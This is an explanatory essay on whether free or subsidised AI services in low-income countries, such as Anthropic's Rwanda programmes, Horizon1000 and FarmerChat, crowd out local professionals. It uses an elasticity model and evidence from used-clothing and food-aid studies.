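# Whether free AI services in low-income countries crowd out local professionals and institutions

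## Free AI services in low-income countries and the argument that they do harm

In the last few years, AI companies, foundations and governments have begun to give AI tools, free or far below cost, to clinics, schools, farmers and ministries in low-income countries. Most of the tools run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A nurse can ask one about a dose, a teacher can have it draft a lesson, and a farmer can describe a sick plant to it aloud. The donors offer these tools because the countries have too few doctors, teachers and farm advisers. Critics worry that free tools could worsen the shortages by taking away work, income or public money that would have supported local people and firms, as they say food aid did to farmers and donated clothing did to garment makers. Economists call this crowding out. Researchers have hardly begun to measure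 it for AI, so the argument that AI causes it rests mostly on an analogy with older forms of aid.

A subsidised AI service is an AI tool that users get free, or for less than it costs to run, because a company, donor or government pays the difference. The free version of ChatGPT on a phone in Kigali is one example, though it isn't presented as aid. A beneficial deployment is a subsidised AI service whose stated purpose is social benefit. The phrase comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. According to Anthropic's *Beneficial Deployments*, a team of that name gives partners free or discounted access to the model for work in health, life sciences, education and economic mobility. The term describes the purpose of a deployment and not its results, which may be good, harmful or negligible.

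### What the givers supply and on what terms

Rwanda hosts two of the best-known programmes. In February 2026 its government signed a three-year memorandum of understanding, usually a non-binding statement of intent, with Anthropic. The memorandum incorporated an education agreement from November 2025, which covered 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators, AI training for public servants, and a Claude-based study assistant for learners in eight African countries. It added support for the Ministry of Health's work on cervical cancer, malaria and maternal deaths. It also gave government software developers training, access to Claude and Claude Code (a programming tool), and API credits, which are prepaid allowances for running the model inside other software.

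In the education part, Anthropic pays for the use of the model, and ALX, an African company that trains people for technology jobs, supplies the teaching. Rwanda's Ministry of Education says in *ALX, Anthropic, and The Government of Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative* that the government offers policy guidance and access to schools but no money. Teachers and civil servants who finish the course get a year of Claude. The study assistant, Chidi, responds to learners with questions instead of solutions, and Anthropic (2025) planned to offer it to all ALX students, who number 200,000 or more. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the ministry's gives a price for the second year.

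The other Rwandan programme is Horizon1000, which the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced in January 2026. They committed $50 million in money, technology and technical support, and they hope to reach 1,000 primary care clinics by 2028. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) calls the programme a pilot. *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* (Jerving, 2026) gives the sum as "up to" $50 million and names Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the next countries. The commitment works out to at most $50,000 a clinic, part of it in software and staff time. GeekWire reported that the tools will help health workers with patient intake, triage, follow-up and referrals, and with finding medical information in local languages. According to Medical Device Network, Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, also wants decision-support tools for the country's more than 60,000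 community health workers.

FarmerChat is a free advice app for smallholders, made by the development organisation Digital Green. Farmers can use it in their own languages and by text, voice, video or picture, according to the agricultural research institute IFPRI (2025). Digital Green started FarmerChat in 2023 with more than 5,000 government extension agents, the public advisers who visit villages to talk about crops and pests, in five Indian states. This history comes from Sharma's *How an AI-Based App Is Bridging the Information Gap for India's Farmers*, written for the Rockefeller Foundation, one of the app's funders. By February 2026 FarmerChat had over a million users in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil and relied on small OpenAI models that Digital Green had adapted, according to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026).

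OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* gives a later count of 2.1 million. The foundation is putting $60 million over three years into six organisations, including Digital Green, to bring AI forecasts of weather and crop disease to 100 million farmers. It says it would like the subsidy to end with national weather and farming institutions running the services and governments and development banks paying for them. The announcements of the two Rwandan programmes contain no comparable plan.

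Until recently, donors committed little money to AI for social good in low- and middle-income countries. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated "very roughly" that they had committed $302 million since 2017, or about $33 million a year. Its researchers started from the only review they could find, which had counted $410 million worldwide. They removed projects for rich countries and counted half the money for projects open to both rich and poor countries. The review's broad definition of AI, which includes "data science" grants, may make the estimate too high, while calls for proposals with no published total make it too low. The researchers thought it very unlikely (under 5%) that they were wrong by more than a factor of ten. They excluded a $25 billion pledge by OpenAI's nonprofit arm for health and "AI resilience". If 1% of that pledge, or $250 million, went to poor countries,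 it would nearly match the estimated total.

The pledges of 2026 are much larger. In September the Gates Foundation promised at least $1 billion over two years, with 40% for education, 40% for health, 10% for farming and 10% for groundwork such as datasets in neglected languages, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). That is about fifteen times Rethink Priorities' yearly figure, although some of it will go to American classrooms and drug discovery. In May the foundation and Anthropic had already committed $200 million over four years. The foundation supplies grants and programme design, and Anthropic supplies usage credits and the time of its technical staff (Quartz, 2026). The grants could in principle pay for a nurse, but the credits can be spent only on Claude.

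### The givers' case

Providers of free AI services begin their case with the shortage of health workers. Gates (2026) wrote in *Expanding access to health care through AI* that sub-Saharan Africa lacks nearly 6 million health workers, and that even the most aggressive hiring and training could not close the gap in the foreseeable future. Rwanda has one health worker for every 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization recommends about four. Gates wrote that the country would need 180 years to catch up at the present pace. Anthropic also cites the shortage, saying that the region has more than a quarter of the world's disease but 3% of its health workers.

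The Borgen Project's *AI Tools Outperform Clinicians in Rwanda Study* also cites a shortage of money. According to a World Bank analysis it quotes, universal health coverage in low-income countries would cost about $60 a person, and governments and donors now spend about $17. The study it describes, which the Gates Foundation funded, explains why donors find AI attractive when money is this short. Five language models answered some 520 questions from Rwandan community health workers better than local doctors and nurses did, at a five-hundredth of the cost per answer. The researchers acknowledged that they scored single replies and not the back-and-forth of a real consultation.

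In education, those offering free AI services point to children's poor reading more than to staffing figures. According to Anthropic, more than half of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read a basic text by age ten, and one-to-one tutoring reliably helps but costs too much to offer widely. In farming, the shortage is again of staff. Sharma reports that a single extension worker in parts of India may serve more than 5,000 farmers.

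All of these claims depend on what would have happened without the service. The givers usually assume that the patient would have seen nobody and the farmer would have guessed. Rethink Priorities reasoned similarly when it judged that existing software is often good enough to improve on "no doctor/expert available". Where no professional is available, the tool has no one to displace. Gates extends the claim into the future with his figure of 180 years, which assumes that Rwanda will keep adding health workers at today's pace. The two sides disagree about whether free AI changes that pace.

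Donors also argue that markets fail poor people. Gates wrote, in a passage quoted by allAfrica, that "the people with the greatest needs often have the least power" over where investment goes, and that companies left to the market will build the most capable tools first for those who can pay. Anthropic likewise describes its work with the foundation as extending AI's benefits "in areas where markets alone will not". allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026) reported that Gates, speaking in Rwanda in July, warned that bringing AI to Africa only after rich countries had benefited would deepen inequalities in health. These are good reasons for somebody to subsidise the tools, but they don't settle what happens to local nurses or programmers, because a subsidised tool can take over their work as easily as a commercial one.

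None of the givers says it wants to shrink local professions, and several say the opposite. Gates promises that the tools "will support health workers, not replace them". Anthropic speaks of capacity building and "local autonomy", and Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation speaks of "strong country ownership" in *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*. Mark Suzman, who runs the Gates Foundation, wrote in its *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026) that progress depends on "strengthening local capacity so that progress endures". Bishop's *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (2026) reports that Suzman has also said savings from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health. The givers and their critics therefore want much the same thing for these countries but disagree about what the gifts will do.

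### The argument for harm

Local capacity means the people, firms and public bodies in a country that are able to provide a service, together with their skills and their means of training successors. The argument that free AI damages it has five premises:

1. The free service replaces local provision and does not merely add to it.
2. Local supply, or investment in it, then shrinks.
3. What the country loses is worth more than its market price.
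4. The free service may end or get worse, and the loss is slow to reverse.
5. Evaluations do not count any of this.

Someone can accept all five premises without concluding that a given programme does more harm than good. The loss would have to outweigh what patients, pupils and farmers gain in the meantime, and the premises don't establish the size of either. If true, they would show that a service can help every person who uses it and still leave the country less able to look after itself.

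The argument that free AI services do harm depends on whether they replace local services. A community health worker who used to telephone a senior nurse might now ask a language model. This replaces local help only when the nurse would have answered. Otherwise, the model adds help that the worker would not have had. The same tool may do both in one afternoon, so replacement is a matter of degree and will differ between a teaching hospital in the capital and a remote health post.

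Replacement by itself need not hurt anyone, since a nurse who gets fewer calls may see more patients. A profession shrinks only if someone responds to the free service by providing less. A private clinic might close after losing its fee-paying patients, a ministry might leave nursing posts unfilled, a school-leaver might pick another career, or an investor might turn down a local software firm because its customers can get Claude free. Lost investment is easy to overlook because a college that never opens has no layoffs to count, and its absence shows up only in a comparison with what would have happened without the free service.

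Losing some local services does little harm. If a free tool does the work of an expensive and mediocre adviser, farmers are better off and the adviser can do something else. The argument that free AI services do harm therefore depends on local capacity having value that its price doesn't reflect. A patient's consultation fee, for example, doesn't reflect the benefit to students who learn by watching, or to a ministry that will need experienced staff to judge the quality of a foreign supplier's product.

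Part of that unpriced value is insurance, which matters only if the free service can fail. The terms described above are short: graduates of the Rwandan course get one year of Claude, the memorandum runs for three years, and Horizon1000 has a target date of 2028. A donor can change its priorities, raise its prices or lose the legal right to supply a model, as in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Although a company can switch a model back on in a day, a country that has stopped training doctors needs many years to replace them, and it needs senior doctors to teach the new ones.

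The harm could be real without the premise about evaluations, but the premise explains how careful and well-meaning donors could miss it. So far, donors have mostly reported use and satisfaction. Anthropic wrote that nine out of ten early users of Chidi had a positive experience. Digital Green cites a 2025 survey in which 70% of farmers had acted on FarmerChat's advice within 30 days and 73% of users were trying a digital advice service for the first time. The 73% figure suggests that the app seldom took users from another app, though those farmers may previously have asked an extension agent.

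The givers know of better methods. Rwanda's education minister, Joseph Nsengimana, has promised to judge the Chidi pilot by "measurable improvements" before expanding it, and the OpenAI Foundation cites randomised trials of weather forecasts for farmers. In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lottery who gets a service, then compare those people with the people who don't get it. Because only chance made the groups different at the start, a later difference between them is good evidence of what the service did. But the comparison covers only the people in the trial and the outcomes that the researchers chose to record. A trial will show whether farmers with FarmerChat harvest more than farmers without it. If the state government responds to the result by hiring fewer extension agents the next year, both groups of farmers lose the same agents, and the difference between them stays the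 same.

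## What crowding out is and how to measure it

Crowding out occurs when outside provision reduces local provision, or investment in it, below the counterfactual, which is the level it would have reached without the outside service. It can therefore occur while local provision is growing. Suppose a district has 40 extension agents and would have hired 20 more over the next five years. A free advice app arrives, and the district hires only 10. The app has crowded out 10 agents, although the district now employs more than before. If the district had instead dismissed 10 agents because its grant from the capital shrank, the app would have crowded out nobody, but comparing staff numbers before and after the app arrived would suggest that it had.

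Crowding in happens when outside provision causes local provision to rise. For example, farmers might learn from the app that their soil could lack nitrogen and start paying a local laboratory to test it. The app would then be a complement to the laboratory, because it raises demand for the laboratory's tests. The same app could also be a substitute for the seed seller's advice, if it lowers demand for that advice.

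People who run aid programmes use some of these words differently. DCED (2017), a donors' standard for measuring the results of programmes that support private business, defines displacement as supported firms expanding in a static market by taking market share from other firms. It uses "crowding in" to mean that firms outside the programme copy the supported firms. A Kenyan company that copied an aid-funded chatbot would count as crowding in under that definition even if it put two other Kenyan companies out of business. The British government's manual for appraising public spending, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), defines displacement as the extent to which worse outcomes nearby offset better outcomes in the area that a policy targets. Neither definition of displacement quite fits a free service from abroad, where the concern is the total that local people and firms provide.

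The displacement rate measures crowding out as the number of units of local provision lost for each unit of outside provision supplied. A well-known estimate comes from American health insurance. Between 1987 and 1992 the United States opened Medicaid, its public insurance for people on low incomes, to 50% more children and twice as many pregnant women. Cutler and Gruber (1995), in *Does Public Insurance Crowd Out Private Insurance?*, estimated that 50% to 75% of the resulting rise in Medicaid coverage was associated with a fall in private coverage. If the expansion caused that fall, the displacement rate was between 0.5 and 0.75, and 25 to 50 of every 100 people who joined Medicaid would otherwise have had no insurance. Private coverage fell mostly because employees took up their employers' insurance less often, though employers may have encouraged this by contributing less to it.

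A crowding-out rate of 0 means the outside service only adds to what exists, and a rate of 1 means it replaces local provision unit for unit. At rates between 0 and 1, people get more of the service in total, but local providers supply less. The rate can also exceed 1. If a private clinic with 300 patients loses 100 of them to a free app and has to close, the country loses 300 units of local care and gains 100 units of outside care, which is a rate of 3. The loss includes the care of 200 patients who never wanted the app. A negative rate, called crowding in, means local provision grows in response to the outside service.

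Measuring displacement requires a common unit for the free service and the local one. For insurance, the unit is simple because a person either has a policy or doesn't. A chatbot's reply is harder to compare with a visit from an extension agent, who can also look at the field. Suppose an app sends 10,000 replies and agents make 300 fewer visits as a result. If each reply counts as one unit, the displacement rate is only 0.03. If ten replies are equivalent to one visit, the app has supplied the equivalent of 1,000 visits, and the rate is 0.3. Because donors publish large usage figures, evaluators who counted each message as a unit would calculate very low displacement rates.

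### Competition, deskilling and dependence

Competition is one way crowding out happens. A local tutoring company can lose pupils to a free AI tutor or to a better local company. If the pupils move to another local company, local people still do the tutoring, so local capacity need not fall. Crowding out can also happen without competition, as when a ministry cancels a training scheme because it expects software to do the job.

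Crowding out is hard to identify in a country that has no radiologists. Suppose its hospitals start using a free AI tool to read chest X-rays. Patients are better off, and no radiologist loses work. But if the health ministry had been about to send four doctors abroad to train in radiology and now keeps them at home, the tool has crowded out four future radiologists. If the ministry had no such plan and would never have made one, the tool has crowded out nobody. Looking at the hospitals can't show which of these happened. The definition should still include lost investment, because otherwise the countries with the least to start with could never suffer crowding out. But this makes crowding out easy to assert and hard to refute, so anyone who claims it should be able to point to specific evidence, such as a line in a draft budget or a similar country that did train radiologists.

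Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a tool does the work. It differs from crowding out, which reduces how much of a service local people provide. If a translator in Kigali loses every client to free AI and retrains as a nurse, that is crowding out, because local translation has shrunk. When the last client leaves, the translator can still translate as well as before. The skill may fade over ten years of nursing, but that would result from losing the clients, so an evaluator who counted both would count one loss twice. The evaluator should also count the nursing that the translator now provides. Deskilling without crowding out is also possible. A colleague might keep every client by correcting machine drafts and, after some years, be unable to translate a contract unaided, even though local people still sell as much translation as before.

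Dependence means being unable to replace a service at reasonable cost if it ends or its terms change. A clinic with an AI tool might keep all its nurses and treat more patients, giving it a displacement rate of zero or below, yet have to close whenever its internet connection fails. If it closes because its nurses no longer know how to decide which patients are urgent, it is dependent, since retraining them would be slow and expensive. If it closes because its dosage charts are on a distant server, it has planned badly but isn't dependent, since it can print them. Staff and patient numbers would be the same in both cases, so a displacement rate of zero is no evidence that a clinic could manage without its tool.

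### A model of output and prices

Garth Frazer's *The Impact of Used-Clothing Imports on Apparel Production in Africa* uses a simple model that helps identify what to measure. The paper studies how donated clothes from rich countries affect African garment makers, and it treats local clothing as a separate market. Second-hand clothes are a close substitute that costs little more than the shipping, so when more of them arrive, people want less local clothing at any given price. A free AI tutor might affect the market for human tutors in the same way.

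The model needs three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

- d is the change in demand for the local good when the supply of the free good rises by 1% and the local price stays the same. It is negative for a substitute.
- s is the change in the amount that local producers supply when their price rises by 1%.
- p is the change in the amount of the local good that buyers want when its price rises by 1%. It is negative.

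Suppose that the supply of the free good rises by 1% and the local price then changes by x per cent. Demand for the local good changes by d + p × x, and supply changes by s × x. The price settles where the two are equal, which gives the change in price:

x = d / (s − p)

Local output changes by s times as much. Calling that change E:

E = d × s / (s − p)

If d = −0.5, p = −1 and s = 1, a 10% rise in the supply of the free good lowers both local output and the local price by 2.5%. If s is instead 0.2, meaning that producers hardly respond to price, output falls by only 0.8% but the price falls by 4.2%. The table adds the two extremes of s, along with producers' takings, which are price times output.

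| Response of local supply to price (s) | Change in local output | Change in local price | Change in producers' takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5.0% | about −5% |
| 0.2 | −0.8% | −4.2% | about −5% |
| 1 | −2.5% | −2.5% | about −5% |
| Very large | −5.0% | 0 | about −5% |

Takings fall by the same amount in every row because p is −1. At that value, a lower price increases purchases just enough to leave total spending on the local good unchanged, so takings depend only on the initial loss of demand. With another value of p the rows would differ, but an output measure could still miss a large fall in earnings. In the second row, the number of lessons falls by less than 1%, which an ordinary survey would probably not detect, while tutors' takings fall by 5%.

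Frazer (2008), in *Used-Clothing Donations and Apparel Production in Africa*, found that used-clothing imports reduced African clothing output. He had no country-level data on clothing prices, so he could estimate only the fall in quantity, not the fall in price that goes with it. If the model is right, garment makers' incomes suffered more than the fall in output alone suggests.

For skilled professions, s is likely to be small at first and to grow with time. Most 45-year-old doctors whose private fees fall will keep practising because they have few better uses for a medical degree, but school-leavers who hear about the lower fees can choose another field, such as engineering. The model therefore implies that a free substitute would lower professionals' earnings some years before it lowered their numbers. An evaluation one year after launch could miss the effect if it only counted practising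 doctors.

Many nurses, teachers and extension agents work for governments, which pay them on a fixed scale. Their pay can't fall in the short run, so only the number of posts can adjust. If d = −0.5 and the free service grows by 10%, a government that responded like the buyers in the model would cut posts, or planned posts, by 5%. Crowding out is therefore best measured by fees for private tutors and clinics, and by vacancies and hiring plans for public services.

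A small trial measures something like d rather than E. If researchers give an AI tutor to 200 families in a large city, some will drop their human tutors, but too few to change the city's tutoring fees. Once every family has the AI tutor, fees fall, some families go back to human tutors because lessons are now cheaper, and the total number of lessons falls by the smaller amount E. A trial can therefore overstate the loss of lessons from a national launch and still miss the loss of tutors' income.

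Elasticities work well for gradual increases in something that already exists, such as the tonnage of clothes reaching a port. The displacement rate is a more natural measure for the launch of an AI service, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The same elasticity can imply different displacement rates, depending on how much people already use the AI. Suppose a city has 10,000 paid consultations a month and E is −0.25. A 10% rise in AI consultations then removes 250 paid ones. If the AI was already providing 20,000 consultations a month, the rise is 2,000 and the displacement rate is 250/2,000, or about 0.13. If it was providing 5,000, the rise is 500 and the rate is 0.5.

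The formulas also cover crowding in. If the free service complements local services, d is positive, and local output and prices both rise. For example, an AI tool that spots possible tuberculosis on X-rays might raise both output and prices at the laboratories that confirm the diagnosis.

### When a free good leaves local output unchanged

Frazer describes two situations in which a large influx of free goods would not reduce local production. In the first, local producers can export freely. If a shirt factory can sell as many shirts as it likes abroad at the world price, it exports more when local buyers switch to second-hand clothes, and neither its output nor its price changes. Few African garment makers could do this in the period Frazer studied, since exports were weak almost everywhere except Mauritius.

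Some professionals can export too. A programmer in Nairobi who loses a Kenyan client to a free coding tool may find one in London. But exporting is a weaker protection against AI than it was against used clothing, because the client in London can use the same coding tool, whereas second-hand shirts in Lusaka don't affect demand for new shirts in Paris. Nurses who want to sell their services abroad usually emigrate, which protects their income but leaves their home country with fewer nurses.

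The second situation is that the free good displaces imports. If people buy second-hand clothes instead of new ones from China, the Chinese factory loses the sale and the local tailor is unaffected. In the formula, d is close to zero. Much of the software in low-income countries already comes from abroad, so this may be common with AI. If a Rwandan school cancels a paid subscription to one American chatbot because another is now free, the school saves money and an American company loses the sale. If a ministry drafts a strategy with Claude instead of hiring foreign consultants, the lost business is again foreign. A local firm would lose only if it had been preparing to compete for the business.

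A study may therefore find no change in local output because producers export, because the free service displaced imports, or because producers had no alternative, as in the first row of the table. Producers in that row lost 5% of their revenue, and only data on prices or earnings would distinguish their case from the other two.

### Who gains and who loses

A fall in price hurts sellers and helps buyers. Suppose that tutors in a town give 1,000 lessons a month at $10 each, and then price and output both fall by 2.5%, to $9.75 and 975 lessons. Their monthly revenue drops by $494, from $10,000 to $9,506. The town as a whole has not lost $494, because buyers now pay less per lesson.

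The tutors still give 975 lessons a month but earn 25 cents less on each, so $244 of their lost income is money that the families buying those lessons now keep. The other $250 was the fee for 25 lessons that the tutors no longer give. In the model, they value the time they get back at only about $3 less than that, because those lessons were barely worth giving. The families who switched to the free tutor did so because they preferred it at the price. The town as a whole is better off, but the tutors are worse off by about $247 a month, which is the $244 in lower fees plus the $3.

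*The Green Book 2026* applies similar reasoning to taxes, grants and subsidies. A transfer costs the payer what it gives the recipient, so apart from any side effects it leaves society no better or worse off. The manual still requires officials to show which groups gain and which lose, because $1,000 is worth more to a poor household than to a rich one. Its formula weights each group's gains and losses by the ratio of the national median income to the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3. A dollar gained by a group with half the national median income counts as about $2.50, and a dollar lost by a group with twice the median counts as about $0.40. If the families are in the first group and the tutors in the second, shifting the $244 from tutors to families is a clear improvement. If the free tutor mainly serves families with good phones and the tutors are poor graduates, the same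 shift counts as a loss.

Economists have compared gains and losses in this way for food aid. NBER's *Does International Food Aid Harm the Poor?* (2005) summarises a study of Ethiopia by James Levinsohn and Margaret McMillan, who estimated that wheat would have cost $295 a tonne in 1999 without food aid, instead of $193. The lower price was worth about $37 a year to the average household that consumed wheat and cost the average household that sold it about $157, when the country's poverty line was about $132 a year. Consumers therefore gained more in total than sellers lost if consuming households outnumbered selling ones by more than about four to one. Roughly 85% of the poorest households bought more wheat than they sold, so the poor benefited more than average. The size of the loss to each selling household helps explain why farmers' complaints about food aid can be justified even where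 the aid reduces poverty.

A similar account for a free AI tutor would need data on what families had been paying for lessons, how many tutors there were, and how well off each group was. It would probably show a net gain for the country, which gets the service for free. Losses to local producers make the country as a whole worse off only if prices don't reflect the true value of something. The tutors' freed time, for instance, has the value used in the model only if they can find something else to do with it, and many won't where graduates are already out of work. *The Green Book 2026* lists more general reasons why market prices can mislead, including firms with the power to overcharge, buyers who misjudge what they are getting, and effects on third parties, such as other employers who later hire a local firm's trained staff.

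## Evidence from donated food, clothing and shoes

Economists have worried since at least 1960 that donated goods harm local producers. Their studies of food, clothing and shoes apply to free AI services only by analogy. All these studies are hard to interpret because gifts often go to places where local production is already in trouble. Food aid follows droughts, and second-hand clothes sell best where people can't afford new ones. If gifts rise in a country while local output falls, something else may be causing both.

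### Used clothing in Africa

The main evidence of harm comes from Frazer, who studied garment production in sub-Saharan Africa between 1981 and 2000. Simply comparing second-hand clothing imports with garment output could have misled him, because a recession can both close garment factories and lead shoppers to buy more second-hand clothes. Imports would then rise as output fell, even if they did not harm local producers.

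He dealt with this by using an instrumental variable, which changes how much of a gift a country receives but can't affect the outcome in any other way. If a lottery decided which countries got the clothes, the lottery would be an instrumental variable. Frazer used geography and donors' habits instead. People in rich countries give clothes to charity without thinking about African factories, and most don't know that charities sell much of the clothing to exporters. The clothes cost more to ship to distant or landlocked countries. Frazer used each rich country's total exports of used clothing, its distance from each African country and a few other geographical facts to predict how much used clothing each African country would import each year. He then checked whether garment output was lower when predicted imports were higher. A recession in Zambia can't change how much clothing Canadians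 give away or how far Zambia is from Canada, so it can't produce that pattern.

In an early draft, Frazer estimated that a 1% increase in used-clothing imports reduced garment output by about 0.28%, with a margin of error from roughly 0.05% to 0.5%. When he left out Mauritius, by far the most successful garment producer in the sample, the estimate nearly doubled to 0.54%. In the published article he concluded that used clothing explained 50% of the fall in African garment employment over the two decades and roughly 40% of the fall in production, so even on his figures most of the lost production had other causes.

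The draft also shows that the production data are thin. Frazer had twenty years of data for South Africa, one year for Uganda and none for sixteen other countries, nine of which had civil wars. The instrument is a more serious problem. His preferred calculations compare each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between countries, including distance. The year-to-year changes in his predictions therefore come mainly from the amount of clothing that rich countries give away, which grew over the period. If cheap new clothes from Asia were spreading through African markets in the same years, it would be hard to separate their effect from that of donated clothing. Frazer did control for the general state of manufacturing in each country, but that wouldn't account for harm that mainly affected clothing production.

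Brooks and Simon (2012), in *Unravelling the Relationships between Used-Clothing Imports and the Decline of African Clothing Industries*, doubted that anyone could establish the cause of the decline from official data. They pointed to other changes since the early 1980s: African governments had opened their markets, their citizens had less to spend, and cheap new clothing had arrived. In Mozambique, many garment factories became import warehouses or second-hand clothes shops.

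Data on the used-clothing trade can be poor. *The phase-out of second-hand clothing imports* (Calabrese, Balchin and Mendez-Parra, 2017) reports that Tanzania recorded $6.4 million of used-clothing imports from China in 2015, while China recorded $28 million of exports to Tanzania. Frazer avoided some of this problem by using rich countries' export records, but those records don't show where the clothes end up. In the late 1980s, for example, Rwanda was a major importer of used clothing and sent half of it on to Zaire, Kenya and Uganda.

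Kenya is a common counter-example because its garment production and used-clothing imports both rose in the 2000s. But trade agreements had just given African factories better access to rich countries' markets, and exporters don't depend on what Kenyans buy. Used clothes could still have reduced production for Kenyan shoppers.

### Attempts to keep used clothing out

In March 2016 the leaders of the East African Community, a regional bloc, announced that they would phase out used-clothing imports to revive their garment industries. Calabrese and colleagues tried to forecast the effect in Tanzania. They asked British exporters what a typical container held and estimated that Tanzania was importing about 540 million used items a year. Its five large garment factories made fewer than 20 million pieces a year and exported 82% of them. Small tailoring businesses might have added another 65 to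 100 million.

At full capacity, the factories could quickly make about 12 million more pieces and hire about 5,000 more people. Traders' associations estimate that Dar es Salaam alone has around 200,000 used-clothing retailers, many of whom would lose their business. Shoppers would mostly have to buy imported new clothes and shoes, which cost nearly seven times as much by weight. China already supplied 63% of Tanzania's imported new garments and would probably gain most.

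These figures suggest that used clothing in Tanzania now competes largely with Chinese clothing, a situation in which Frazer's model predicts little harm to local output. They don't show that his estimate for earlier decades was wrong. If used clothing had helped to close factories in the 1980s and 1990s, few would have been left by 2016 for a ban to protect. An industry may not come back when a gift stops, so removing the gift is a poor test of whether it did harm.

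Rwanda set a duty of $2.50 a kilogram on used clothes, while its neighbours, including Tanzania, charged $0.40. But the Rwandan government also tried to attract garment manufacturers in other ways. It gave one new factory, C&H, tax exemptions, infrastructure and help with training its workers. Any growth in Rwandan garment output could be due as much to those incentives as to the duty.

Calabrese and colleagues found no evidence that bans or phase-outs had worked elsewhere, though hardly anyone had studied the question. Smuggling made many of these measures ineffective. Tanzania itself banned used underwear in 2003, but the researchers estimated that it still imported more than 60 million pieces of used underwear and nightwear a year.

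### Food aid and the price of grain

The worry that food aid discourages local food production goes back to a 1960 article by the economist Theodore Schultz. Abdulai, Barrett and Hoddinott (2005), in *Does food aid really have disincentive effects?*, set out the reasoning. Food aid raises the supply of food more than it raises demand, so prices fall. Farmers then earn less and have less reason to buy better seed or tools, and traders have less reason to build stores or buy lorries. The country grows less food in later years than it would have without the aid. This worry led American lawmakers to require the Bellmon determination before food aid is supplied.

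Whether donated food takes sales from local farmers depends on who gets it. Farmers lose a sale if the family would otherwise have bought a sack of wheat, but not if the family had no money and would have gone hungry. Aid can also raise demand for other goods, because a family that no longer has to buy wheat can spend the money on vegetables or a goat.

African statistics seem to support Schultz. Food production per person in sub-Saharan Africa fell steeply between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while food aid to the region rose nearly fivefold. Surveys of Ethiopian households looked just as bad at first, as Abdulai and colleagues found that families receiving food aid differed sharply from other families in how much they worked and in other behaviour that critics blame on aid. But the aid may not have caused these differences, because aid programmes choose whom to help. If they give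 free food to people who are too disabled to farm, recipients will work less than their neighbours because of their disabilities, not because of the food.

The apparent harm vanished once the researchers compared households that had similar land, family size and location, and whose heads were similar in age, sex and education. In their figures for whole countries, with suitable controls, food aid seemed if anything to have raised food production per person in the short term. They warned readers not to make too much of this and presented the paper mainly as a lesson in method.

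Comparing recipients with their neighbours can't reveal a fall in the local price of grain, because both groups face the same price. Any resulting loss of production should appear in the national figures, which Abdulai and colleagues took as evidence that the effect is usually small. But national averages can hide a large loss in one district.

Tadesse and Shively (2009), in *Food Aid, Food Prices, and Producer Disincentives in Ethiopia*, tested directly whether food aid lowers local prices, using monthly prices of three commodities in three markets from 1996 to 2006. Larger shipments in one year were associated with lower producer and consumer prices the next. The effect appeared only for internationally traded commodities. Shipments below 10% of domestic production seemed harmless, while larger ones showed signs of disrupting local markets.

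The 10% threshold comes from one country over one decade and relies on monthly aid figures approximated from annual totals. The same figure would not apply to other goods, still less to software. The finding that small donations have little effect and large ones have more is more likely to hold elsewhere.

### How much wheat Ethiopian farmers lost

Ethiopian wheat was far above the threshold. In 1999 donors sent the country 663,000 tonnes, while Ethiopian farmers grew about 1.1 million tonnes. In *Does Food Aid Harm the Poor?*, Levinsohn and McMillan (2004) estimated that wheat would have cost about 50% more without the aid. They couldn't observe that price, so they calculated it by assuming that when the price rises by 1%, buyers take 0.6% less wheat and farmers grow 0.45% more.

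Under the same assumptions, a price 50% higher would have led farmers to grow about a fifth more wheat, or some 220,000 tonnes. Since 663,000 tonnes of aid arrived, each tonne displaced about a third of a tonne of local production. The country still had much more wheat in total than it would have had without the aid.

This rate is probably too high. The calculation treats every tonne of aid as if it had gone on sale, although some of it fed people who couldn't have bought wheat. It also assumes that Ethiopia would have imported no extra wheat if the aid hadn't come. Christopher Barrett and two colleagues had earlier found that American food aid replaced imports and left local production unchanged.

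Levinsohn and McMillan concluded from surveys of about 16,500 households that cheap wheat helped the poor most. Only 12% of rural households had any income from wheat. Among households that bought or sold wheat, purchases minus sales came to about 8% of the budget for the poorest and only 1% or 2% for the richest.

But the researchers left out Schultz's later steps. As they acknowledged, higher wheat prices might have encouraged farmers to invest, and that investment might eventually have brought prices back down. Their study is good evidence about the immediate effect on poor families, but it provides little evidence about whether Ethiopia became less able to feed itself.

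### Why later aid to Ethiopia did less

In 2005 Ethiopia started the Productive Safety Net Programme, which gives food or cash to people who are short of food year after year. Arega and Shively (2019), in *Food aid, cash transfers and producer prices in Ethiopia*, tracked the prices of teff (the country's main traditional grain), wheat and maize in 37 zones from 2007 to 2010. In a simple analysis, emergency food aid seemed to lower all three prices a month later. After adjusting for rainfall, harvests, population and the season, they found only a weak effect on teff. An extra kilogram of emergency aid per person was associated with a teff price about 1% lower the next month. Food from the safety net programme did not clearly lower any of the prices.

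In 2009, aid reached 18% of the country's production of the three grains, well above the level at which Tadesse and Shively had seen signs of trouble. Shively worked on both studies, and he and Arega thought the new programme probably explained the different results. Under the programme, communities chose households that were chronically short of food, which are the least likely to buy farmers' grain. Deliveries were more predictable than emergency shipments. People who had to work in return for food or cash did so outside the main farming season, so the programme didn't draw them away from their own fields.

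This explanation is plausible, but the researchers couldn't test it directly because they had no comparable zones with badly targeted aid in the same years. Grain prices also swung widely at the time, which makes a small effect hard to see, and zone-wide averages may hide larger falls in particular districts.

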